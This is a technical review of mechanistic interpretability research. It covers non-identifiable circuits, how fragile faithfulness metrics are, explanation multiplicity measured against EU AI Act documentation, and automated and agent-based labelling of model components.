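- **Circuit first.** Find a circuit that makes no errors on its own, then interpret each of its units as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The interpretation has to be consistent, so that computing a gate from its inputs gives the same value as running the network and reading the unit.
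- **Algorithm first.** Choose an algorithm for XOR, then search for groups of units that match its variables with an IIA of 1.

A search starting from circuits found 85 that made no errors. They averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. A search starting from only two algorithms found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. These totals exclude trivial rewordings, such as swapping 0 and 1.

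The totals still exaggerate the number of rival explanations. In the four-unit network above, six of the 16 possible sets of hidden units give the right answers alone, but four of those six only add units to one of the two circuits already described. Méloux and colleagues required a circuit to make no errors but allowed it to contain superfluous parts. They also counted the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But two rivals are enough to show that an explanation isn't identifiable, and double counting can't easily explain the perfect IIA scores for two different algorithms.

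The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. Language models may also have fewer competing explanations because they have to use the same weights for many tasks, but they are very different from networks trained on logic gates.

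Nobody can list every circuit in a larger network, but it is still possible to find counterexamples. The team trained an image classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with a few very small layers at the end. Those last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. If several explanations let us predict and control the network, we can use whichever is most convenient. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously. They note that Wu and colleagues made a similar argument in the dispute over interpretability illusions, when they defended directions found by DAS because these still support prediction and manipulation.

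Whether the difference between the two accounts of the four-unit network matters depends on which predictions we need. They give the same predictions for every ordinary input but different ones for interventions. One account is based on h1 and h2, the other on h3 and h4. Someone who believes either account will expect the network to fail without that account's two units, but it keeps working. If the behaviour were dangerous and an engineer tried to remove it by deleting one of these circuits, the behaviour would remain.

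The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit is stricter and would reject each of these circuits, because the full network still works without the circuit's units. The test would accept the whole network, with the explanation that two mechanisms run in parallel. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring a causal justification for leaving any part of the network out. They don't claim that this would always leave a single explanation.

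The physics comparison applies only to explanations that agree on every prediction their users care about, including predictions about interventions. For an audit, somebody has to specify those predictions.

### Settings that change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the details of the ablation. They identified six choices:

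- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
- what to put in place of the original activations
- whether to ablate at every word or only at certain positions
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to ablate the circuit itself or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

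Wang and colleagues scored the IOI circuit at 87% by ablating whole heads, although they had specified the circuit as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every position lowered the score, and so did using activations from a single other sentence instead of averages. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages.

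The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Suppose the full model's lead for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 2. The average leads are equal, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

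Some of these differences aren't errors, because the connections a circuit needs can depend on the type of ablation. For example, one compiled transformer computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, and three search methods based on resampling seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the circuit that resampling implies, all three recovered it perfectly.

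Two analysts who disagree about this connection have therefore answered different questions, which they could discover by comparing their methods. A disagreement that comes from the order of averaging is harder to excuse.

### Finding a circuit again

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) later tested whether a search finds the same circuit when repeated on resampled data. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling from the original dataset with replacement, then ran the search on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. An index of 1 means the circuits are identical.

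The index averaged 0.56 across three tasks and three models. One cause is that a connection's importance varies widely between sentences, even when researchers measure it exactly. Fast approximations add more noise, and when a search keeps only the top-scoring connections, small changes in score can produce a different circuit.

Changing the settings could have a larger effect. For IOI in an instruction-tuned Llama model with about a billion parameters, two versions of the search produced circuits that shared one connection out of 14, an index of 0.071. But both circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts, so neither was a serious candidate for an explanation, and their low overlap is much less worrying than it would be between good circuits.

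*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also warns against treating instability as proof that an explanation isn't identifiable. Some of the variation may come from small samples or poor approximations. Better methods could remove that variation, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data.

### Apparent agreement

Settings can also make two circuits look more alike than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model and a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The average Jaccard index between the two lists was 0.666, which suggests that the models rely on many of the same heads.

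However, many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. Two selections made this way will share many heads, whatever those heads do. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the index fell to 0.028.

They also compared groups of connections instead of heads. The overlap index between the two models was 0.163, and a random baseline that took account of the scores gave 0.155. Running the search again on a single model gave 0.78 to 0.80, but random choices of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for the same kind of comparison.

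Some conclusions were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked several training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or represented attention heads differently. They acknowledge that this doesn't show the search found the same components each time.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Low overlap between circuits may not matter if they compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten more words. It then reads the first five again and has to predict the target. The researchers made five versions of the task, four using words from different frequency bands and one using a mix. They searched for a circuit three times per version in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

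The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rarer words were usually larger. But in the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for the same band differed almost as much as circuits for different bands. The average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Most of the variation was therefore unrelated to word frequency, so the differences between circuits don't by themselves show that the models process rare and common words differently.

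The researchers then took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the connections shared by all the versions. These extra connections helped with the other versions 81% to 97% as much as with their own band, whereas specialized connections should have helped mainly with their own. Interchange interventions between bands also suggested that the models represent the words in interchangeable ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization.

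To check that their analysis could detect a difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the analysis found the difference. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing.

The circuits weren't fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The likely reason is that the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the components in the circuits for common words.

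How a circuit is run could also hide these patterns. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections, so a circuit that hardly works could easily get an excellent score.

### One task, thousands of settings

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026), a single-author preprint, examines whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would make compatible statements to a regulator. Mahale varied many settings at once, using GPT-2 small and the IOI task.

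Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, the kind of ablation, the altered sentences used for comparison, the score, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed, which selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale publicly committed to the plan before the main run, so the results couldn't influence which options were included.

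The plan contained 18,480 combinations of settings, which the paper calls specifications. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program converted into a short statement for the documentation. In the main version, the statement gives the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

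| Statement | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Six others combined | 21.7% |

The flip rate is the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different statements. If n_c specifications give statement c and there are N in total, it is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

This came to 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it could not have been much higher than 89%.

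Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other, and a regulator who received both would probably agree, but they may differ mainly because the circuits differ in size. IOI takes several steps in sequence, so a full account has to include both earlier and later layers. A small circuit might contain only the last steps, while a large one might include all of them along with a lot of early processing.

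### How much of the disagreement is about size

The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Some of this low overlap is unavoidable because the comparison includes circuits of all sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. Even if the largest circuit contained the smallest, their Jaccard index (shared connections divided by all distinct connections in the two circuits) would be 0.1%.

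To separate out the effect of circuit size, Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, and also tried leaving size out of the statement. The same comparisons for randomly chosen circuits provide a baseline.

| Comparison | Circuits from the search | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Pairs of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Pairs of equal size, with size dropped from the statement | 27.1% | 38.2% |

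At equal sizes, the search is clearly more consistent than chance. The first row makes it look worse than chance, which is misleading because large random circuits involve every part of the model and all lead to the same statement.

The 27.1% is better evidence of real disagreement than the 73.2%, because differences in size can't explain it. But it averages results that varied widely with circuit size. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always gave the same statement. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed in the main version of the statement. So analysts would often disagree even about circuits small enough for a person to read.

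No other single choice explains the disagreement. If everyone used the same score, the flip rate would still be 59.4%, and fixing any other planned choice would have a much smaller effect. The kind of ablation and the altered sentences most affected a circuit's size, while the score most affected the statement. So a standard that fixed only the kind of ablation would leave most of the disagreement.

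### Whether the circuits were interchangeable

These circuits could in principle be another case of phantom specialization, with different connections doing the same computation. Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but two circuits that are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it was 0.015.

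Mahale concludes that the circuits were not interchangeable. That seems right, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has many rival mechanisms for IOI. The smallest circuits, which had 10 connections and accounted for 2,492 of the 7,561 specifications, were right on about 51% of examples. That is about what guessing between two names would give, so these circuits can't do the task, and there is no reason to expect them to succeed on the same examples.

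This can't be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and made their few mistakes mostly on different examples. A useful follow-up would keep only circuits above some minimum accuracy and measure how often their statements differ.

Mahale's results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the search method, score and threshold fixed for each model and changed only the words. In their four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Mahale changed nearly everything and kept circuits that performed far worse. It is quite possible that careful analysts using similar methods find interchangeable circuits, while the full range of published methods produces circuits with little in common.

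Discarding specifications also changed the mix of scores. One of the four scores, comprehensiveness, measures how much removing the circuit hurts performance. Almost none of the specifications that used it were discarded, compared with 63% to 78% for each of the other three scores. Just over half of the surviving specifications therefore used comprehensiveness, instead of the planned quarter. A different mix could have changed both the flip rate and the most common statement.

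It is even less clear whether these results apply to other models and tasks. Mahale planned a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the preprint appeared.

### The EU documentation duty and the filability rule

Mahale chose short statements as the outcome because of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. Annex IV, as Mahale quotes it, requires this documentation to include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

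None of these passages mentions circuits. A provider could describe a system's general logic without any mechanistic interpretability, and the law doesn't specify how often analysts must agree. Mahale argues that if a provider does offer a circuit as evidence, that evidence has value only if a second analyst would reach a compatible conclusion.

The proposed test, which Mahale calls filability, compares the share of specifications that give the commonest statement, π*, with a tolerance α. The statement passes if

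π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the specifications must agree. Only 41.1% agreed on the most common IOI statement, so it fails. Mahale also tried more and less detailed statements, and versions written for people affected by a decision. The best of these had only two possible values and reached 72.9% agreement, which also fails.

The rule's advantage is that a regulator doesn't have to decide which method is right. But a provider could exploit it by choosing the specifications. Suppose 60 of 100 specifications give the most common statement. Adding 100 near-copies of one of those 60 raises the share to 80%, and the statement passes. Mahale requires a citation for every option, which would prevent invented methods but not a biased selection of published ones. It would be safer for the auditor to choose the specifications, or for a standards body to publish a list.

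A provider could also make the statement so vague that every circuit supports it, such as "The answer depends on several parts of the model." The statement therefore needs to imply predictions that could turn out to be false, and the auditor should test those as well.

### What an audit should fix and report

Such audits have no accepted standard, and Barez and colleagues describe the standards of the field as still evolving. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that both of the conflicting papers on group multiplication passed peer review, so peer review doesn't fill the gap. They propose a public platform where researchers can attach replications, criticisms and negative results to published claims, and where guidelines develop from what proves useful. They would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on,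 so that readers can see which claims lose support if an experiment or assumption fails.

The studies above suggest a fairly specific list for a claim about a circuit.

| Fix before the analysis | Report afterwards |
|---|---|
| The exact statement, and how a circuit would support or contradict it | How often each possible statement occurred |
| The model version and the set of inputs | Results on new inputs and for each type of input |
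| The search method, ablation, score and threshold | Every combination tried, including crashes and discarded results |
| The range of circuit sizes and a minimum accuracy | Agreement among circuits of equal size, and how accurate they were |
| Whether to compare heads, connections or behaviour, and how to break ties | Overlap next to a random baseline of the same kind |
| The tolerance for disagreement | Whether the circuits succeed on the same examples |

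Fixing these things in advance matters because researchers have many options. If an analyst can choose a score after seeing the results, one of the four scores in Mahale's study may well support the preferred statement. The plan should still include several defensible methods. Otherwise, agreement between analysts may only show that they followed the same instructions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. This threshold would be a poor test on its own, because the random baseline in Sheng and Fu's repeated searches came close to it, and the copying task shows that circuits can fall far below it and still do the same computation.

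An auditor should run each analyst's circuit on the other analyst's inputs, keeping only the connections in that circuit. If both circuits work about equally well, and removing the same components has the effects that both analysts predict, the analysts may be describing the same mechanism in different ways. If their predictions differ, the auditor can remove those components from the full model to see which analyst is right.

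Independent analysts can also agree on a wrong explanation, because they may use the same library with the same default settings. The default numerical order, for example, made two lists of attention heads look alike. Changing the defaults is an easy way to check for this. Lan and colleagues also recommend running the method on random models or scrambled labels, where it should find nothing convincing. They warn against treating any such checklist as proof that a study is sound.

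## How AI systems write explanations and how these are scored

Most readers remember a circuit by its labels, such as "name mover" and "previous-token head", but interchange interventions don't test those labels. In the hand-built same-or-different network, B1 is 1 when the first two inputs are equal. The inputs could represent shapes in one experiment and the positions of light switches in another. The weights and the result of every interchange would be identical, but "the first two shapes are the same" would describe B1 correctly only in the first experiment.

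A label adds a claim to the circuit because it connects part of the network to something outside it. This claim can be wrong even if the circuit is right. For example, a researcher could find the correct heads for IOI but describe one as detecting gift recipients when it actually copies any name that hasn't been repeated.

### How much of the work the labels do

John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that interpretability is about the link between a model's variables and what they stand for. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but its mathematics doesn't depend on them. Someone could use the same model for how room temperature and exercise affect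 sleep, or replace every word with a random string. We would then have to work out what each variable stands for, just as we do with neurons. Even if a variable is labeled "tree", we have to check that it reliably tracks trees.

The main objection in the comments is that size matters too. A model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000. The commenter accepts Wentworth's point about labels but thinks his title is too strong, and suggests saying that logical and probabilistic systems can also be inscrutable messes.

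This seems right. Structure can also be informative before anyone knows what the variables mean. A researcher who found the Clock algorithm without knowing that the tokens were numbers would still learn that the network adds angles. But we can't answer many questions about language models, such as which features respond to requests for medical advice, without labels.

### Explain, simulate and score

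Labelling by hand is slow, so Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron is highly active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A language model that sees only the explanation simulates the neuron by predicting its activation at each token of other passages.
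3. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

They applied this method to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

An explanation can score highly and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on the words "Monday" to "Friday" and 0 on everything else, and the explanation is "days of the week". On 100 tokens that include each weekday once but no "Saturday" or "Sunday", the simulated activations match the real ones exactly, so the correlation is 1. If two of the other tokens are "Saturday" and "Sunday", the simulator wrongly predicts activity on both, but the correlation is still 0.84.

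Jing Huang and colleagues proposed two stricter tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). One checks whether the neuron is active on all the texts that fit the explanation and on no others. For the weekday neuron, this would reveal false positives on two of the seven days. The other treats the explanation as a causal claim and checks whether changing the neuron's activation changes the model's output as though the concept had changed. They applied both tests to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. Even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect that the explanations implied.

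### What replaced the original method

Researchers still use simulation, but they have changed what the explanations describe and added other checks. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels groups of neurons from a circuit instead of single neurons. Each group gets one description of the input words that drive it and another of the output words it promotes or suppresses. A language model then uses each description to predict the corresponding effects. The score is again a correlation.

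The change helps because passages where a neuron is active can give a poor idea of its role. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect a word much later in the text. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position.

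The ADAG paper compares machine-written labels with human ones for eight groups of neurons that a model uses to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For descriptions of inputs, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.77 for the machine's labels and 0.78 for the human ones. For descriptions of outputs, the machine's labels scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best, which gives its labels an advantage that the human labels probably lacked.

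Newer measures address false positives more directly. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses one called purity, which tests whether an explanation distinguishes real texts that strongly activate a feature from those that don't. Another measure, responsiveness, tests whether natural texts that fit the explanation consistently activate the feature. Responsiveness would catch the mistake about weekends if the texts included enough Saturdays and Sundays.

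*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that tests its own explanations with adversarial cases and then revises them in response to a language model's criticism. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) instead checks machine-written explanations against the data they summarize. For one kind of analysis, which estimates how much each input word mattered, 59 of 68 claims passed. This check can catch invented numbers, but it can miss a wrong conclusion drawn from correct numbers.

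### An agent that plans its own experiments

In all the simulation methods, people decide in advance which data the explainer sees. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Tal Haklay and colleagues built an agent that chooses its own experiments. The agent uses Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 example prompts and a circuit that people have already found, and it analyses the circuit's components one at a time.

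The agent has a tool for looking up token positions and three for studying a component:

- attention patterns, which show where a head attends
- the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into predictions for the next word
- activation patching.

In each round, the agent interprets the latest results, proposes several hypotheses and requests new experiments, often with prompts it has written. Its instructions require it to run at least some patching experiments. When it judges that it has enough evidence, it writes a short description. Claude then groups components with similar descriptions.

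The agent examined head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of Wang and colleagues' name movers. It first noticed that the head attends to the person who isn't giving anything. It then tried sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with a company and a client in place of people. It concluded that the head identifies human recipients in social situations but doesn't do so for companies.

The description captures the head's main behaviour on IOI but goes well beyond the published account. The agent also reported that patching the head doesn't transfer specific names, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' evidence from the weights that name movers copy the names they attend to.

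Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuit analyses.

| Task | Groups in the published analysis | Components | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6 | 18 heads | GPT-2 small |
| Greater-Than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLPs | GPT-2 small |
| Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads | GPT-2 small |
| Colour of a named object | 3 | 27 heads | GPT-2 medium |
| IOI | 7 | 14 heads | Pythia-160M |
| Which object is in which box | 4 | 64 heads | LLaMA-7B |

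(The 18 heads in the first row are the original IOI circuit without its eight backup name movers.)

GPT-5 judged each of the agent's descriptions by choosing the published description closest to it. This test is fairly lenient, because a description only has to be closer to the right answer than to the other published descriptions for the same circuit, and Greater-Than has only two to choose from.

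The team analysed every component three times and grouped the results five times per analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. As a baseline, Claude received a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment and wrote its descriptions in one pass. Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human analyses. The agent was no better overall than the baseline.

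This could mean that the extra experiments added little, or that their benefit couldn't show up in the scores. The agent often tested whether its hypotheses held for new kinds of sentence, which the baseline couldn't do. But the judge saw only the final descriptions, so a well-tested explanation and a lucky guess could get the same score.

### When the published answer is doubtful

Some disagreements may come from errors in the human analyses. An earlier study had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran the model on 150 examples of general text, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

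The original label was part of an account of IOI, so the head could behave more consistently on IOI sentences. The result still counts against using "previous-token head" as a general description. It doesn't establish a better one, because at 42% the behavior is common enough that a description should include it, but not common enough to describe the head fully.

The box task raises a similar problem. Given a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. An earlier study assigned 40 heads to a group that supposedly attends to the correct object and copies it to the output. Haklay and colleagues checked these heads on 500 examples and found that only 12 gave the correct object their highest attention in more than half the examples. Across all 40, one head did so in 90% of examples and another in 2%. If an agent described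 these two heads differently, it would lose marks for disagreeing with the published group, even though it might be right.

### Memory and informed guessing

Claude's training data may also have included the papers whose findings it was supposed to rediscover. Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it experimental results or web access. Its answer included all 16 heads from five of the published groups, in the right roles, and listed only two heads wrongly. GPT-5, the judge, gave a less accurate version and credited it to the wrong organisation.

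Memorisation was easy to miss in the agent's ordinary work. Claude didn't say that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms, although the one-pass system once wrote "name mover". Claude's descriptions also contained mistakes, even though it could recall most of the right answers when asked directly. So an imperfect score isn't evidence that a model hasn't seen the answers.

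Even a model that hasn't memorised a paper may be able to guess its findings. Claude said it didn't recognise the box task, but from a single example it suggested that some heads link objects to boxes, others use the question to find the right box, and later heads retrieve the object. This is close to the published account, and a sensible person might propose something similar. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned anything from its experiments.

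To test how much Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its IOI experiments. They randomly rearranged the numbers in each result and mixed them with the originals:

(1 − α) × original result + α × rearranged result

The results are intact when α is 0 and entirely scrambled when α is 1. If Claude were simply repeating what it remembered, the noise should have made little difference. Both systems got substantially worse once α exceeded 0.7, so memory can't fully explain their performance.

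They barely got worse at lower levels of noise. This could be a sign of memorisation, but a careful analyst could also recover the pattern. Suppose a head gives the recipient's name 0.87 of its attention on every prompt. With α at 0.6, the name's share falls to about 0.35, and a larger false peak of about 0.52 usually lands on another word. If the false peaks fall on different words in different prompts, the recipient will still stand out.

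The decline at high noise shows that the agent's conclusions depend on the experimental results, but not how much memory contributes in ordinary use. The agent's instructions require it to base its conclusions only on those results, so it might report scrambled results faithfully even if it remembers the right answer. With clean results, the same memory could still help it choose between hypotheses.

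### Scoring groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't depend on published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, giving one head the other's weights should barely change the model's predictions. They make two kinds of swap. One exchanges the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ), and the other exchanges the weights that determine what it writes (OV). The distance between two heads is

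½(√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the next-word probabilities move. It is 0 if the swap changes nothing.

The score for a set of groups is the average silhouette, a standard measure of clustering. For each head, let p be its average distance to the other heads in its group and q its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette is

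(q − p) / max(p, q)

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.4, the silhouette is 0.5. It is negative if the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives averages for the five tasks the team scored this way.

| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
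| Colour of a named object | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Which object is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored much better than random ones, and both AI systems usually scored in between. The systems' results also varied a lot from run to run. On every task except the one with boxes, the best run from at least one system matched or beat the experts. That comparison favours the systems, because it counts only the best of many runs, chosen after seeing the scores. But researchers could also use the score to choose between runs when no published answer exists.

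On four of the tasks, groups with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' groups, but on IOI in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship. The experts' own groups scored only 0.02 on the colour task, which could mean either that the groups are poor or that swapping weights misses what those heads have in common. Heads in different layers may do the same job but read their inputs from different directions, so swapping their weights could break both. Conversely, two heads that hardly affect the output would look alike even if they did different things.

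The score also doesn't measure whether the descriptions are correct. Swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the induction heads wouldn't change the groups or the silhouette score. Haklay and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

### A benchmark for labels

One way to reduce memorisation is to use circuits that nobody has written papers about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, created AgenticInterpBench from 84 of the planted circuits in InterpBench. They left out IOI because the agents might remember it. They used each network's source program to describe each of the 163 components and give it one of five tags, such as "aggregator" for a component that combines information across positions.

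Khan and colleagues also built an agent called HyVE. For each component, it does the following:

1. It plans an observation, writes the code and summarizes the result.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It plans an intervention, specifies which results would support or refute the hypothesis, and runs the test.
4. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it proposes another one, taking the failure into account.

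HyVE receives the list of tags only after it has analysed every component, so the tags can't influence its hypotheses. It then writes a description of each component and of the whole task. Two language models score these descriptions, and the lower score is used. On a sample of 17 components, their judgments agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
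|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents look better when judged by their tags than by their descriptions. Qwen chose the right tag for two thirds of the components, but its descriptions scored only 0.25. An agent that always answered "mapper", the most common tag, would be right 44% of the time. The scores for task descriptions are also weak evidence about mechanisms, because HyVE receives examples of the network's inputs and outputs and could sometimes infer the task from those. Barez and colleagues mention a related 2026 finding that tools for reading a model's internals gave agents no clear advantage over studying its behaviour.

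Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually based their initial hypotheses on what they had observed. More of the failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run, or unresolved hypotheses. This is worrying because the tests should separate a correct explanation from one that merely sounds plausible.

They also tried HyVE on a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a normally trained model. Claude described 8 of the 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 described 6 correctly and 3 partly correctly. This suggests the method can work outside the benchmark, but the answers were already public, so memory could have helped here too.

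### Learning to find the circuit

HyVE and the agent from Haklay and colleagues both start from a circuit that someone else has found. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains a network, called a policy, to find circuits. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy's choices to earn more reward. The policy writes no labels, so the circuits it finds still need to be explained.

The policy works on GPT-2 small, which has roughly 32,000 connections at this level of detail. EAP-IG first ranks these and keeps the top 3,000. The policy then repeatedly removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, or all the remaining ones out of a component, until it decides to stop or reaches a limit. After each removal, a run of GPT-2 with the removed connections patched from an altered prompt shows how faithful the remaining circuit is. The reward is the change in

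w(1 − k/3000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of connections left, f is the faithfulness of the circuit and τ is a target set separately for each behaviour. The coefficients w and λ weight the two terms. The policy earns reward for making the circuit smaller, but because λ is large, it loses much more if faithfulness falls below the target.

Khadka trained a single policy on four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, then used it without further training on seven other behaviours, such as choosing the right pronoun or naming the capital of a country. The resulting circuits had 480 to 1,175 connections. A circuit can earn a high reward without reflecting the real mechanism, so Khadka made three further checks:

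- **Necessity.** Removing the circuit from the full model reduced the faithfulness score to between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 is the score with every connection cut.
- **Specificity.** Random circuits of the same size scored 0.00 on every behaviour.
- **Recovery of known components.** Six of the behaviours had published components to compare with, and the circuits included 42 of the 44.

These results are encouraging, but the checks are fairly easy to pass. Removing hundreds of influential connections might break almost any behaviour, so it would help to know whether unrelated behaviours survived. A random circuit may fail only because its connections don't form a path from the input to the output. The recovery check penalizes missing components but not unnecessary ones, so a circuit that included all of GPT-2 would score 44 out of 44. The policy has never read a paper about GPT-2, though,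 so it can't have recalled the published circuits as Claude did.

The policy mostly did worse than ACDC in a comparison covering the three kinds of behaviour it was trained on and the seven new ones. Khadka first gave it a short round of extra training on each new behaviour. At a faithfulness of about 0.9, ACDC found the smaller circuit on nine of the ten behaviours. On IOI, its circuit had 211 connections, compared with 1,123 for the policy's. Finding a circuit took the trained policy about 2,500 runs of GPT-2, while ACDC averaged about 8,300. But the extra training took about 40,000 more runs for each new behaviour, which is more than ACDC needed for any of them, and the original training took around 600,000. Khadka doesn't claim an overall saving and presents the result as evidence that a system can learn a general procedure for finding circuits.

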